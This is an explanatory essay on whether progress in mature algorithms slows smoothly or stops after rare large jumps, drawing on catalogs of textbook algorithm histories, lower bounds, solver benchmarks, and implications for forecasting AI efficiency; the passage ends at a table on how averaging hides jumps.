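# How progress in mature algorithms ends: gradual slowing or rare jumps

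## The two patterns and the ideas needed to tell them apart

An algorithm is an unambiguous sequence of instructions for solving a clearly defined problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order. Most problems have several algorithms, some of which need far fewer steps than others. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for faster ones, but for many well-studied problems that search has slowed or stopped. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 textbook problems and found that fewer of them improved in each later decade than in the 1970s. A slowdown like this can happen in two ways. The gains may have shrunk, with each new algorithm improving on the previous one by a smaller amount. Or the gains may have stayed large but become rare, until there were none left to find.

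Sherry and Thompson leave the cause open, and their possible explanations fit both patterns. Some problems may already have had the best possible algorithm, so no further jumps were possible. Or researchers may have taken the easy ideas first, leaving ones that are harder to find, which makes improvements rarer, or worth less, which makes them smaller. They also suggest that researchers may have turned to approximate algorithms, which give an answer close to the right one. That would slow progress even if plenty of ideas remained.

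### Bounds, plateaus and ceilings

An algorithm family is all the algorithms that solve one precisely stated problem. Sherry and Thompson count 18 algorithms in the family of comparison sorting, where an algorithm can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time to see which comes first. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, an algorithm can instead count how often each number occurs and write out the sorted list without comparing anything, so the limit described below does not apply to it. Sherry and Thompson treat this kind of sorting as a separate family.

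Bubble sort, one of the simplest comparison methods, goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. For n items it can need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Time complexity is how the number of steps grows with n, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms, so bubble sort's is n². Mergesort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. The halving takes about log₂ n levels, and merging takes at most about n comparisons on each level, so its time complexity is n log n. On a million items, bubble sort may need 500 billion comparisons and mergesort about 19 million.

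The upper bound of a family is the time complexity of the best algorithm anyone has found. The true minimum may be lower than that, but it cannot be higher. For comparison sorting the upper bound is n log n. A lower bound comes from the other side: it is a proven minimum that no algorithm for the problem can beat. (If the proof assumes an unproved conjecture, the bound is conditional.) Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, uses sorting to show how a lower bound can itself improve. An easy argument gives n, since every item has to go somewhere. A better argument counts possibilities:

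- A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the algorithm has to tell all of them apart.
- Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can separate at most 2ᵏ orders.
- The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, and log₂(n!) grows as n log n.

With three items, for instance, there are six orders. Two comparisons can separate only four, so every method sometimes needs a third.

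The upper and lower bounds of comparison sorting match, so it is an optimal family and only constant factors can still improve. The number of comparisons can't fall much further. For a million items, the counting argument gives a minimum of about 18.49 million comparisons, and mergesort never needs more than about 18.95 million. Programmers can still make sorting faster in practice, for example by using a processor's fast memory better, but such gains don't change its time complexity.

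A plateau is a period in which the chosen measure of a family does not improve. The ceiling is the best performance that any algorithm could reach on that measure. Fewer steps mean better performance, so a lower bound on steps puts an upper limit on performance. Measured by time complexity, comparison sorting has been on a plateau since 1945. A plateau alone shows only that nobody has found a better algorithm, which could be because the problem was neglected. Only a matching lower bound shows that the plateau is at the ceiling. The counting argument provides one for comparison sorting, so its time complexity cannot improve further.

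### Smooth deceleration

The usual formula for progress that slows as it nears a ceiling is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + A·exp(−gt))

Here x is performance at time t and K is the ceiling. The constant g is the growth rate when x is still far below K, and A fixes the starting level, since x(0) = K/(1 + A). The relative growth rate, meaning growth as a share of x, is

g(1 − x/K).

The relative growth rate of x falls from 90% of its original value at a tenth of the ceiling to 10% at nine tenths. The absolute gain per year, g·x·(1 − x/K), rises until x reaches half of K and then falls, so smooth deceleration describes only the later half of the curve.

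For algorithms, x is usually the logarithm of efficiency, because improvements multiply. A tenfold speedup adds one unit to log₁₀ of efficiency, whatever the starting point. Suppose the ceiling K is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above some baseline and g is 0.2 per year. At the midpoint, efficiency doubles in a year. Eleven years later it is growing by 28% a year, and about nine years after that by less than 5%. Progress never quite stops in this model, and the slowdown is visible on a plot years in advance. The height of the ceiling is harder to estimate, and if the data end near the midpoint, the uncertainty about K can be as large as K itself.

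Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the standard explanation for this slowing from the economics of research, which is that each idea can be found only once and further improvements take more and more effort. AI researchers have already collected some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli's equations have no ceiling, though. If research effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls by the same proportion every time the level of technology doubles, yet the level eventually passes any finite limit. Shrinking gains are therefore weak evidence that a K exists, because they fit both a field that is approaching its limit and one that has no limit but where improvements get harder to find.

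### Step-like exhaustion

Sherry and Thompson contrast algorithms with computer hardware, which improved smoothly for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Improvements in algorithms, they write, are "large, but infrequent". A simple model of such a history starts with a finite stock of possible jumps. Each jump i has a size sᵢ, the amount by which it would raise x, and a random time Tᵢ at which researchers find it. Performance is the starting level x₀ plus the sizes of all the jumps found so far:

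x(t) = x₀ + the sum of sᵢ over every jump with Tᵢ ≤ t

The ceiling is x₀ plus the whole stock. The family is on a plateau between arrivals, and the plateau after the last arrival is permanent. Comparison sorting, measured by time complexity, is close to the smallest possible case, with one jump from the simple n² methods to mergesort.

A numerical example shows what exhaustion looks like while it is happening. Suppose a family of algorithms has four jumps of equal size left, each with a 2.5% chance per year of being found. The expected wait for the next jump is ten years, because any of the four will do. After that, the expected waits grow to about 13, 20 and then 40 years, even though the jumps stay the same size. Researchers in the forty years before the last jump would see exactly what they would see in the first forty years of the permanent plateau after it, which is no jumps at all.

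Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested a related model on 25 technologies, including batteries, lamps and computer displays. Their Step And Wait model, fitted on a logarithmic scale, gives each improvement a random size and a random waiting time. It predicted the most recent five years of performance better than smooth curves did, including the logistic. This is decent evidence that real technologies can move in jumps, but it applies only partly to algorithms. Sood and colleagues tracked the performance of the best product on sale, which they note can stay flat for years because of production constraints, agreements between competitors or regulation. Some of their steps may therefore come from the way companies release products. Their model also always predicts another step, because it doesn't assume a finite stock of improvements that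 can run out.

### Where the patterns overlap

The two patterns can occur together: progress can come in jumps and still slow down, because the jumps can shrink. Sood and colleagues found that steps tended to be smaller and closer together in technologies that had already had many, but stayed large in technologies with long average waits between steps. A finite stock of possible improvements would also produce smaller steps over time if researchers tended to find the biggest ones first.

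The other reason is arithmetic. If every jump in the stock has the same constant chance h per year of discovery, the expected share found by time t is 1 − exp(−ht). The expected distance to the ceiling then shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, as it does in the final stretch of a logistic curve. On average, then, running out of jumps produces a smooth deceleration. The two patterns differ in how widely progress scatters around that average. If the jumps are equal in size, then when half of them should have arrived, the standard deviation is 25% of total progress for a stock of four. For a stock of 400 it is 2.5%, and the steps would hardly be noticeable on a graph. Averaging over a hundred families hides the steps in the same way, even if every family moved by rare jumps.

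To tell the patterns apart, it helps to ask how much of the total progress came from a few large jumps, and whether later jumps were smaller or just took longer to arrive. The answers affect what to expect next. When progress slows gradually, the gains shrink for years before it ends, so a forecaster can extend the trend. But a plateau may be either a pause before another large jump or the end of progress, and the record looks the same in both cases. Forecasters of AI software have to assume one pattern or the other, and often don't say which. That assumption matters a lot because Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware or more human researchers.

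### Training efficiency

In machine learning, the closest counterpart to an algorithm's speed is training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition of efficiency that also covers inference, which means running the finished model. By that definition, one model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation in either training or inference.

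*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures a change in training efficiency by comparing two methods. If the old method, called the reference algorithm, needs an amount of computation C to reach some level of performance, and the new one needs C/10, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether progress in language models came from many small improvements or a few large ones, the same question that Sherry and Thompson's data raise for textbook problems. They expect the answer to make future gains easier to predict.

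Sorting a list is an exactly defined task with a checkable answer. A language model's performance is a score, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen, and no counterpart to sorting's n log n bound fixes the least computation needed to reach a given score. Sherry and Thompson excluded progress on benchmarks such as chess ratings from their study for much the same reason. Without such a bound, we can only judge from the shape of the record, which so far shows no obvious bend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a decade of steady exponential improvement, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, as is a long run of small jumps.

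## Assembling the record: what the catalogs of algorithm histories contain

Textbook problems offer a cleaner record than language models do, but until recently claims about progress in algorithms rested on a few favourite examples. In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had raised performance far more than faster processors had. The council's evidence came from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as a factory's production schedule. One such plan would have taken 82 years to compute in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of their study, object that this is a single case and nobody knew whether it was typical.

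### Building the catalog

To get a fairer sample, Sherry and Thompson picked the 11 subfields most commonly covered in courses at 20 leading computer science departments, including combinatorics, cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, which gave 57 books because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades. They used the chapters, subheadings and indexes to decide which problems the field considered important, then searched journals, theses, course material and Wikipedia for other algorithms that solve the same problems. The search covered more than 1,137 research papers. They dropped any problem that no research paper had addressed, which removed classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This left 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

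Most of those algorithms do not count as progress. Sherry and Thompson include only exact algorithms, which guarantee a fully correct answer, and they count a new one as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case time complexity, which is based on the largest number of steps that any input of a given size can require. They chose this measure because it needs no assumptions about typical inputs and because most papers report it. Even the widely used quicksort doesn't qualify as an improvement on mergesort, because it is fast on most lists but can need about n² steps on an unlucky list of n items. The catalog has 276 entries: the first algorithm in each of 113 families, and 163 improvements, an average of 1.44 per family.

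The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. Sherry and Thompson's early draft had 128 families, including a sorting family with 25 algorithms. They later made comparison sorting a separate family. The share of families that improved in the 1970s rose from 30% in the draft to 34% in the published version, but the average number of improvements per family hardly changed and the median rates of progress did not change. *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023), a thesis from the same research group, later resolved some ambiguous classifications and arrived at 118 families. A difference of a few percentage points between decades is therefore weak evidence of a real change, but the typical rates look reliable.

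### From time complexity to rates of progress

To give each improvement a size, Sherry and Thompson pick an input size n and compare the number of operations that the old algorithm i and the new algorithm j need:

Improvement = Operationsᵢ(n) / Operationsⱼ(n)

A ratio of 10 means that a computer can solve ten problems of that size in the time it used to need for one. To turn the ratio into an average annual rate over t years, they use the compound-growth formula:

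Yearly improvement = (Operationsᵢ(n) / Operationsⱼ(n))^(1/t) − 1

The average rates of improvement cover only the years since 1940. Otherwise, algorithms that go back to ancient Greece would have average rates close to zero, however much they had improved since the arrival of computers.

The number of operations comes from the time complexity, without constant factors. This could mislead, because an algorithm with a lower time complexity may need so many more operations at each step that it is slower in practice. The best-known case is matrix multiplication, where the constants in the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

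To find out how common this is, Sherry and Thompson repeated the comparison with constants included. Only 11% of the papers gave the full number of steps, so where possible they worked it out from the pseudocode, the outline of a program that authors usually publish. Counting sort, for instance, has a time complexity of n, but its pseudocode goes through the data in four loops, so it takes 4n steps. They could do this for the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families, and the improvements were almost the same size with constants as without. In the families that had gone from exponential to polynomial time, the constants had even fallen, by 28% on average. They couldn't check the other 35% of families. As they acknowledge, a complicated algorithm's steps are harder to count and its constants are more likely to be large, so the catalog may overstate the improvement in some of those families.

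### The maximum subarray problem

The history of the maximum subarray problem shows how the formulas work. The problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, −9, the answer is 4, 2, −1, 6, which adds up to 11. The mathematician Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and solved it by brute force, trying every start and end and adding up the numbers in between. His second algorithm kept a running total as the end of the run moved along, so each new end required one addition instead of a whole new sum.

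Michael Shamos then split the list in half. The best run lies in the left or right half or crosses the middle, and solving each half the same way takes on the order of n log n steps, as in mergesort. In 1982 Jay Kadane found that one pass through the list is enough. His algorithm tracks the best sum that ends at the current number and starts a new run whenever that sum falls below zero.

| Algorithm | Date | Time complexity | Steps at n = 1 million | Gain over the previous one |
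|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenander, brute force | 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | – |
| Grenander, running totals | by 1978 | n² | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |
| Shamos, halving | 1978 | n log n | about 2 × 10⁷ | about 50,000 |
| Kadane, single pass | 1982 | n | 10⁶ | about 20 |

At a billion steps per second, and ignoring constants, the brute-force method would take 32 years on a list of a million numbers and Kadane's a thousandth of a second, a combined speedup of a trillion times. Gill (2024), in *How Big Trends in Computing are Shaping Science*, reports the same figure from a talk by Jayson Lynch, one of the MIT researchers behind the later catalogs. Lynch compared it with a hardware gain of about 30,000 times over some 30 years.

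The family's time complexity has not improved since 1982. Kadane's algorithm already runs in linear time, which is also the lower bound, because every algorithm must read all n numbers, any of which could change the answer. David Gries published another linear algorithm in 1982, but the catalog does not list it as an improvement because it only matches Kadane's.

Progress in this history came in shrinking steps of 6, 4.7 and 1.3 orders of magnitude. Kadane's gain had to be small because Grenander and Shamos had already covered 10.7 of the 12 orders of magnitude between brute force and the lower bound, leaving only a factor of 20. The shrinking is therefore not a sign that researchers were running out of ideas. Anyone who did this calculation in 1979 would have known the largest gain still possible, but not how long it would take to find.

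The annual rate doesn't show any of this, including that nearly every year had no improvement. The family's rate is 93% a year if t covers the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, and about 25,000% a year if t stops at Kadane's algorithm.

Other histories can be harder to date. Matrix chain multiplication is the problem of finding the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations, and checking every order takes exponential time. In 1953 Richard Bellman invented dynamic programming, which builds up a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems. Sadashiva Godbole used it in 1973 to get an n³ algorithm for matrix chains, and in 1981 T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing found one that takes n log n. Liu charts the n³ algorithm at 1953, the date of the general technique, which makes the plateau before Hu and Shing 28 years long. Counting from Godbole's paper makes it eight. The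 choice of date greatly changes the wait between jumps, but it doesn't change the size of the final jump, a factor of about 50 billion at n = 1 million.

### How unevenly the families improved

Families in the catalog differ so much that an average is not very informative. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of these received little attention from researchers, some already had an optimal algorithm, and some remain too hard to solve at the sizes considered.

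At the other end, 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year, nearly all because of a move from exponential to polynomial time. In exponential time, each unit added to the input multiplies the work, while in polynomial time the work grows as a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. Four dials with ten digits each give 10,000 combinations, which a patient thief could try, but with 50 dials, trying them all is close to impossible.

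About 31% of the families started at exponential time or worse, which left a lot of room for jumps of this kind. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges data to minimize average lookup time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the time for this problem from exponential to n³, and Hu and Alan Tucker cut it to n log n the same year. No one had improved on that time complexity when Sherry and Thompson published half a century later.

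The typical family improved much less, at a rate that depends on the input size, n. At n = 1,000, the median improvement was 6% a year, and 18% of families improved faster than computer hardware. At n = 1 million, the median was 15% and 30% of families outpaced hardware; at n = 1 billion, the median was 28% and 43% did. Hardware performance, on the benchmark that Sherry and Thompson use, rose about 50,000-fold from 1978, or roughly 32% a year. The rates rise with n because a better time complexity gives a bigger speedup on larger inputs. In nearest-neighbour search (finding the stored item most similar to a given one), the total gain is 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million.

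Families averaged 1.44 improvements each over several decades, so a typical family had one or two jumps and long periods without improvement. The median of 15% a year therefore does not describe steady annual progress. Sherry and Thompson also estimated how often families move between classes of time complexity. From 1940 to 2019, a family at n³ had on average a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and a family at n² had a 0.5% chance of moving to n. At those rates the expected waits are about 65 and 200 years, though the averages include families that had no better algorithm left to find.

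Sherry and Thompson base their contrast between algorithms and hardware on these numbers. The contrast is real, but the counting rule makes it sharper by leaving out gains that don't change time complexity. The numbers also limit what we can learn from the catalog about the end of progress, because we can check whether later jumps were smaller only in families with two or more improvements.

The picture is more mixed for computing as a whole. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues predicted that once chips stopped shrinking, gains from software, algorithms and hardware design would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and would also suffer from diminishing returns. According to *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary by the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, speedups may be dramatic at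 first, but later improvements may be smaller and take a great deal of effort. This forecast includes both jumps and shrinking gains, but it covers whole computer systems, where engineers can go on tuning one part after another once the big savings are gone. A catalog of time complexities doesn't include that tuning, so the forecast and the catalog can both be right.

### The fall since the 1970s

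Sherry and Thompson report that 34% of the algorithm families known by then improved in the 1970s, the highest share of any decade. Liu puts the 1970s peak at 33% and the share for the 2010s at 7%.

This is good evidence that improvements became rarer. It doesn't measure their size, because a family counts once whether its new algorithm is twice as fast or a trillion times faster.

Liu's survey of lower bounds gives the most support to the simplest of Sherry and Thompson's explanations, that many families already had an optimal algorithm. Sherry and Thompson point out that the shift towards approximate algorithms could be an effect of the slowdown as well as a cause, since researchers may have turned to them because exact algorithms had stopped improving.

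The choice of problems probably matters too. Liu notes that textbook problems tend to be very well studied, so work on them is likely to be more complete than in computer science at large. The age of a problem also has an effect. The maximum subarray family made all its progress within about five years of Grenander's first algorithm, and optimal search trees made theirs in a single year. If early bursts like these are common, a catalog's rate of improvement will fall unless new problems keep entering it. Sherry and Thompson found that the number of new families did fall after the 1970s, when it was 23. Part of that fall may be real, and part may be because a problem first posed in 2012 has had little time to get into a textbook. Some of the decline from 34% to 7% could therefore come from the sample getting older, even if algorithms for new problems are no harder to improve than before.

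### What the catalog leaves out

Restricting the catalog to exact algorithms and worst cases makes the families comparable, but it excludes much of what programmers would call progress. The catalog omits heuristics, which usually work well but come with no guarantee, and quantum algorithms, because suitable machines were not available. It also omits improvements for special cases of a problem, unless a textbook treats the special case as important in its own right.

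Worst-case time complexity can miss much of the progress on a problem. For the general travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the exact solution to an instance with 85,900 stops. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, cite this case to show how hard the problem is, since the solution took 136 years of processor time and an analysis tailored to that one instance, but it is also evidence of great progress.

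Sherry and Thompson set the improvement rate to zero for algorithm families that go from one exponential algorithm to another. They reason that going from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ steps at n = 1 billion is an astronomical gain on paper, but no computer could ever finish either calculation. The same is true of the travelling salesman problem with a thousand cities. But the rule ignores real gains on small inputs. With 20 cities, checking every order means checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, while the 1962 dynamic programming method takes about 400 million steps, some six billion times fewer. Some of the many families with no measured progress are cases like this.

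Parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors, don't count either, because the total work stays the same. Damian Tontici cataloged them separately in a 2024 thesis. According to its abstract on Algorithm Wiki, the MIT group's online database, more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. Li and colleagues put the typical speedup at 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and about a million times on a supercomputer. The number of processors limits these gains, so continued progress in parallel algorithms does not show that researchers are still finding ways to do less work.

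### Memory

In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) traced how memory use has changed in the same families, covering 118 families and more than 800 algorithms. They measured auxiliary space, which is the working memory an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. Like time complexity, this measure ignores constant factors. Only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm had analysed its memory use. Rome and other members of the group derived 638 of the figures themselves.

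As with running time, memory use improved greatly in a few families and not at all in many. Nearly 80% of the families never improved on the memory use of their first algorithm. The rest all improved faster than the access speed of DRAM (a computer's main working memory), which has risen by about 3% a year since 2000, and most also improved faster than DRAM capacity, which has grown by about 24% a year.

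The reasons for the lack of improvement are probably different, though. In 84% of the families, the best algorithm needs no more working memory than its input takes up, so there was often little memory to save. The maximum subarray problem is an extreme case, because brute force stores only a handful of numbers. Shamos's faster algorithm used slightly more memory, and Kadane's removed the tradeoff between speed and memory.

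Other plateaus may come from neglect. Rome and colleagues identify ten families that still use a lot of memory and expect progress once researchers work on them, since work on similar problems has often succeeded. If they are right, these families will still see jumps.

### Approximation

Li and colleagues studied how much time approximation algorithms save. These algorithms have a guaranteed limit on their error. For the travelling salesman problem with n cities, one takes n³ steps and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The researchers collected 332 approximation algorithms for the 118 problems. For each problem, they compared the best approximation algorithm with the best exact one at several input sizes and error limits.

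About a fifth of the problems have benefited substantially from approximation. In annual rates, 85–90% of problems show no noticeable speedup from it, several show more than 1,000% a year, and very few fall in between. The sample partly explains why so few do. Of the 118 problems, 60 have no approximation algorithms, often because the answer is yes or no and cannot be approximated, and another 30 have none that suited the comparison, so only 28 could show any gain. Jeffrey Li's earlier thesis, whose abstract is also on Algorithm Wiki, covered only problems that have both exact and approximation algorithms. About a sixth of those had enormous gains and about half had minimal ones, which leaves roughly a third in between.

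The largest gains again come from replacing exponential-time algorithms with polynomial-time ones. Li and colleagues plot the history of the travelling salesman problem for cities on a map, with straight-line distances. It has one enormous jump, to the first polynomial-time approximation, followed by several smaller ones as later algorithms lowered the exponent, eventually reaching linear time with large constant factors. At n = 1 million, 2ⁿ has about 300,000 digits, so the first jump is an improvement of about 300,000 orders of magnitude. Going from n³ to n adds another 12. As with maximum subarray, the later steps had to be small because little improvement was still possible after the first.

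Li and colleagues describe progress as coming in waves, with exact algorithms peaking in the 1970s, parallel ones in the 1980s and approximation still growing. The suggested shift of researchers from exact algorithms to approximation can explain at most part of the decline in progress on exact algorithms. In every decade since the 1970s, approximation algorithms have improved on what was available for about 8–12% of the problems. That share did not rise sharply as the share of families with a better exact algorithm fell from a third to 7%, although by the 2010s it was at least as large.

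## Choosing a measure: why one history can look smooth or stepped

The catalogs of textbook problems show long plateaus and rare jumps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected performance records and concluded that improvements tend to be incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Yearly gains in those records varied but were rarely zero, while a typical algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's catalog improved only once or twice in several decades. Both findings can be right because the two studies measured different things.

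### Six domains up to 2013

Grace studied SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. A SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a whole formula true. The main operations research problem was mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming where some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. In Go, a player one stone weaker needs about one extra stone at the start for an even game.

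| Area | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Performance on competition problems | 5–15% a year |
| Chess | Elo rating of the best programs | About 50 points a year |
| Go | Playing strength | About one stone a year |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | Exponential, about half of it from hardware |
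| Mixed-integer programming | Solving speed | Doubling about every year |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Steeply diminishing gains |

These historical rates average over very uneven progress. Grace compared the best solving times for 189 industrial and handcrafted SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, two years apart. Some took almost as long the second time and others a tiny fraction of the original time, with the rest spread almost evenly in between. On average, solving times fell by 19% a year, more than the 5–15% in Grace's summary. They fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% from 2009 to 2011. In mixed-integer programming, some software versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. A Go competition offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen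 in one year and did not change over another three.

Hardware may be one reason the totals look smooth. Grace estimates that faster computers produced about half of the progress in chess and Go. Hardware improved steadily throughout, which makes jumps in the other half harder to see in the total. With hardware held fixed, nearly all the progress in chess between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. In factoring, Grace could not separate the effect of hardware from that of better algorithms. The record-breaking calculations used about 10,000 times as much computation by the end of the period as in 1990, so the rate of 5.5 digits a year partly reflects how much computation people were willing to use.

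Grace also warns that people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. A competition planned in advance is therefore better evidence than a history compiled afterwards. The physics figures, for instance, come from a report that argued for funding such simulations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises a similar concern about mixed-integer programming. On one set of 1,892 problems, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a trend the paper calls "surprisingly consistent". But the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such software, designed the benchmark and ran the analysis.

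### Gains that time complexity leaves out

Because time complexity ignores constant factors, any history in this measure consists of steps and plateaus, however steadily the software improves.

A measure of theoretical progress can miss large practical gains. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran software from both ends of that period on the same computers. They describe theoretical progress in linear programming as quite limited, yet the best available software became about nine times faster. The gains came from making better use of the many zeros in large problems, simplifying problems better before the main calculation, and parallel processing. For mixed-integer programming, software became about 50 times faster, on top of a 20-fold gain from hardware. This speedup came from a long list of techniques, including rules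 for finding good solutions early and ways to detect symmetry, so that the software doesn't search equivalent solutions twice. Many of these techniques help each other, and Koch and colleagues see no meaningful way to divide the credit among them. When so many techniques contribute, overall speed can rise fairly smoothly even if each one arrives all at once.

SAT solving has a similar history. Every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, so time complexity reflects little of the practical progress. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on 20-year-old computers. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

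How often progress is measured also affects whether it looks smooth or stepped. The free chess program Stockfish gained up to 46 Elo points between versions 16 and 17, but users of the interim version 16.1 already had up to 27 of them. A chart of major versions only would show these two gains as one larger step. The major versions have improved by similar amounts, with gains over the previous major version of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for versions 17 and 18, and 44 for version 19, released in 2026. The developers measured these gains in matches against earlier versions of the program. The figures are not annual rates, because the time between releases varies, but they show that even a very strong program can keep improving through many small changes.

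### Steps on single test problems

A solver's average speed seems to improve smoothly partly because the average covers hundreds or thousands of test problems. Individual problems often behave more like the families in the catalog. Koch and colleagues describe a typical course for a problem in mixed-integer programming. It first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of better algorithms, and progress is then steady until the problem counts as easy. After that, further speedup comes mostly from hardware.

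One SAT problem in Grace's survey shows how large the first step can be. In 1994 the solver reached the 3,000-second time limit without finishing. Solving it took 0.21 seconds in 1996, 0.09 in 1998 and 0.01 in 2001. The first gain was therefore at least 14,000-fold, and the next two were about twofold and ninefold. The hardware used isn't clear, but two years of faster processors could explain only a small part of the first gain. The researcher João Marques-Silva chose this problem and others to illustrate fast progress, so they don't show what is typical.

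A time limit can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 hours at first, software halves the time every year, and the benchmark stops each run after 24 hours. The benchmark will record the problem as unsolved for the first five years, then as solved in the sixth, when the time falls to about 16 hours. The first recorded time helps distinguish this from a real jump. Steady progress usually produces a first time just under the limit, while a real jump can produce one far below it, as with 0.21 seconds against a limit of 3,000 seconds.

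The choice of problems and time limit also strongly affects the average. On 149 problems, 62% of a standard collection from 2017, none of the software from around 2001 found the answer within 24 hours. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that modern software solves them in 104 seconds on average. That is a speedup of at least 830 times, with no known upper limit, because nobody knows how long the old software would have needed. Koch and colleagues treat such problems separately, since one could produce any speedup by adding more of them and raising the time limit. They say their 50-fold average considerably underestimates the progress. A 50-fold speedup over two decades is a doubling about every three and a half years, compared with 13 months on the Gurobi executive's benchmark. Part of the difference may be a real slowdown, since the periods differ, but the test problems and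 the treatment of unsolved ones could account for much of it.

Newly solved problems also affect the measured speedup between consecutive versions of one program. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) compares version 8.0 with its predecessor on 1,708 test runs. The average speedup was 17% overall but only 12% on problems that both versions could solve. The new version solved 1,478 within the time limit and the old one 1,445. Part of a modest, smooth-looking gain therefore came from a small number of newly solved problems.

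A recent result in SAT solving shows the same thing on a larger scale. For *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of SAT formulas. The formulas in a family share an origin, such as one kind of circuit design. The team compared each specialist with the best of four competition-winning general solvers for that family, on formulas the agent had not seen. The specialists were 12 times better on average, or five times better when the time needed to check their answers is included. A general solver that the team assembled from more than a hundred early specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

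The twelvefold average describes very few of the families. Excluding checking time, the specialists were more than 1,000 times better on 17% of them and brought no gain on about a third. On a logarithmic scale, that 17% accounts for at least 47% of the average gain. The score counts a failed run as 1,200 seconds, twice the time limit, so the size of the largest gains depends partly on the limit. Still, most of the big gains probably reflect real changes of method. For example, one specialist recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the rooks cannot fit, where a general solver would search. Green and colleagues found that the agents invented no new algorithms and took their methods from the existing literature. The comparison covers only one date, but on a chart of average SAT performance over time it would appear as a single moderate step, which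 would hide the thousandfold gains on some families.

### How pooling hides jumps

Averaging over families has the same effect as averaging over test problems. For example, 100 families might each make exactly one jump, a thousandfold speedup, with 40 jumping in the first decade and 24, 14, 9 and 5 in the next four. The table shows three summaries of the total speedup since the start. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the speedups, and the arithmetic mean averages the speedups themselves.

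| End of decade | Families that have jumped | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 401 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 83 | 640 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 78 | 219 | 780 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 87 | 407 | 870 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 92 | 575 | 920 | 1,000 |

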